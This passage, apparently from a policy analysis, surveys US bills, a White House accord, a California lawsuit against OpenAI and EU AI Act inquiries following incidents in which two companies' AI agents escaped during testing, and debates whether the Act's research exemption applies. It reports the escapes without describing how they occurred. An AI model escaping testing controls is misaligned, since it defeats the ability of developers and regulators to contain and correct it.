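| House and Senate bills on shutdowns, security standards and liability | Proposed in July, September and October | None unless Congress passes them |
| White House accord | Signed September 29 | None |
| Lawsuit against OpenAI in California | Filed September 29 | Depends on the court |
| EU requests for information | Sent, with the Commission assessing the replies | Yes, under the AI Act |
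| EU formal investigations | In preparation | Could lead to fines |

Like the NRC in 1979 and California's regulators in 2023, the Commission could act because legislators had given it powers before the failure. European legislators did this while faith in AI was rising, so disillusionment didn't produce the one law that officials have used against the companies so far. Negotiators added most of its rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT's success in late 2022 made the technology look more powerful.

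Even the Commission's powers may not be enough. The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. The people who spoke to Bloomberg about the planned investigations argued that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly. If the companies win the dispute, European legislators will have to decide whether to close the gap, possibly after the public has lost interest.
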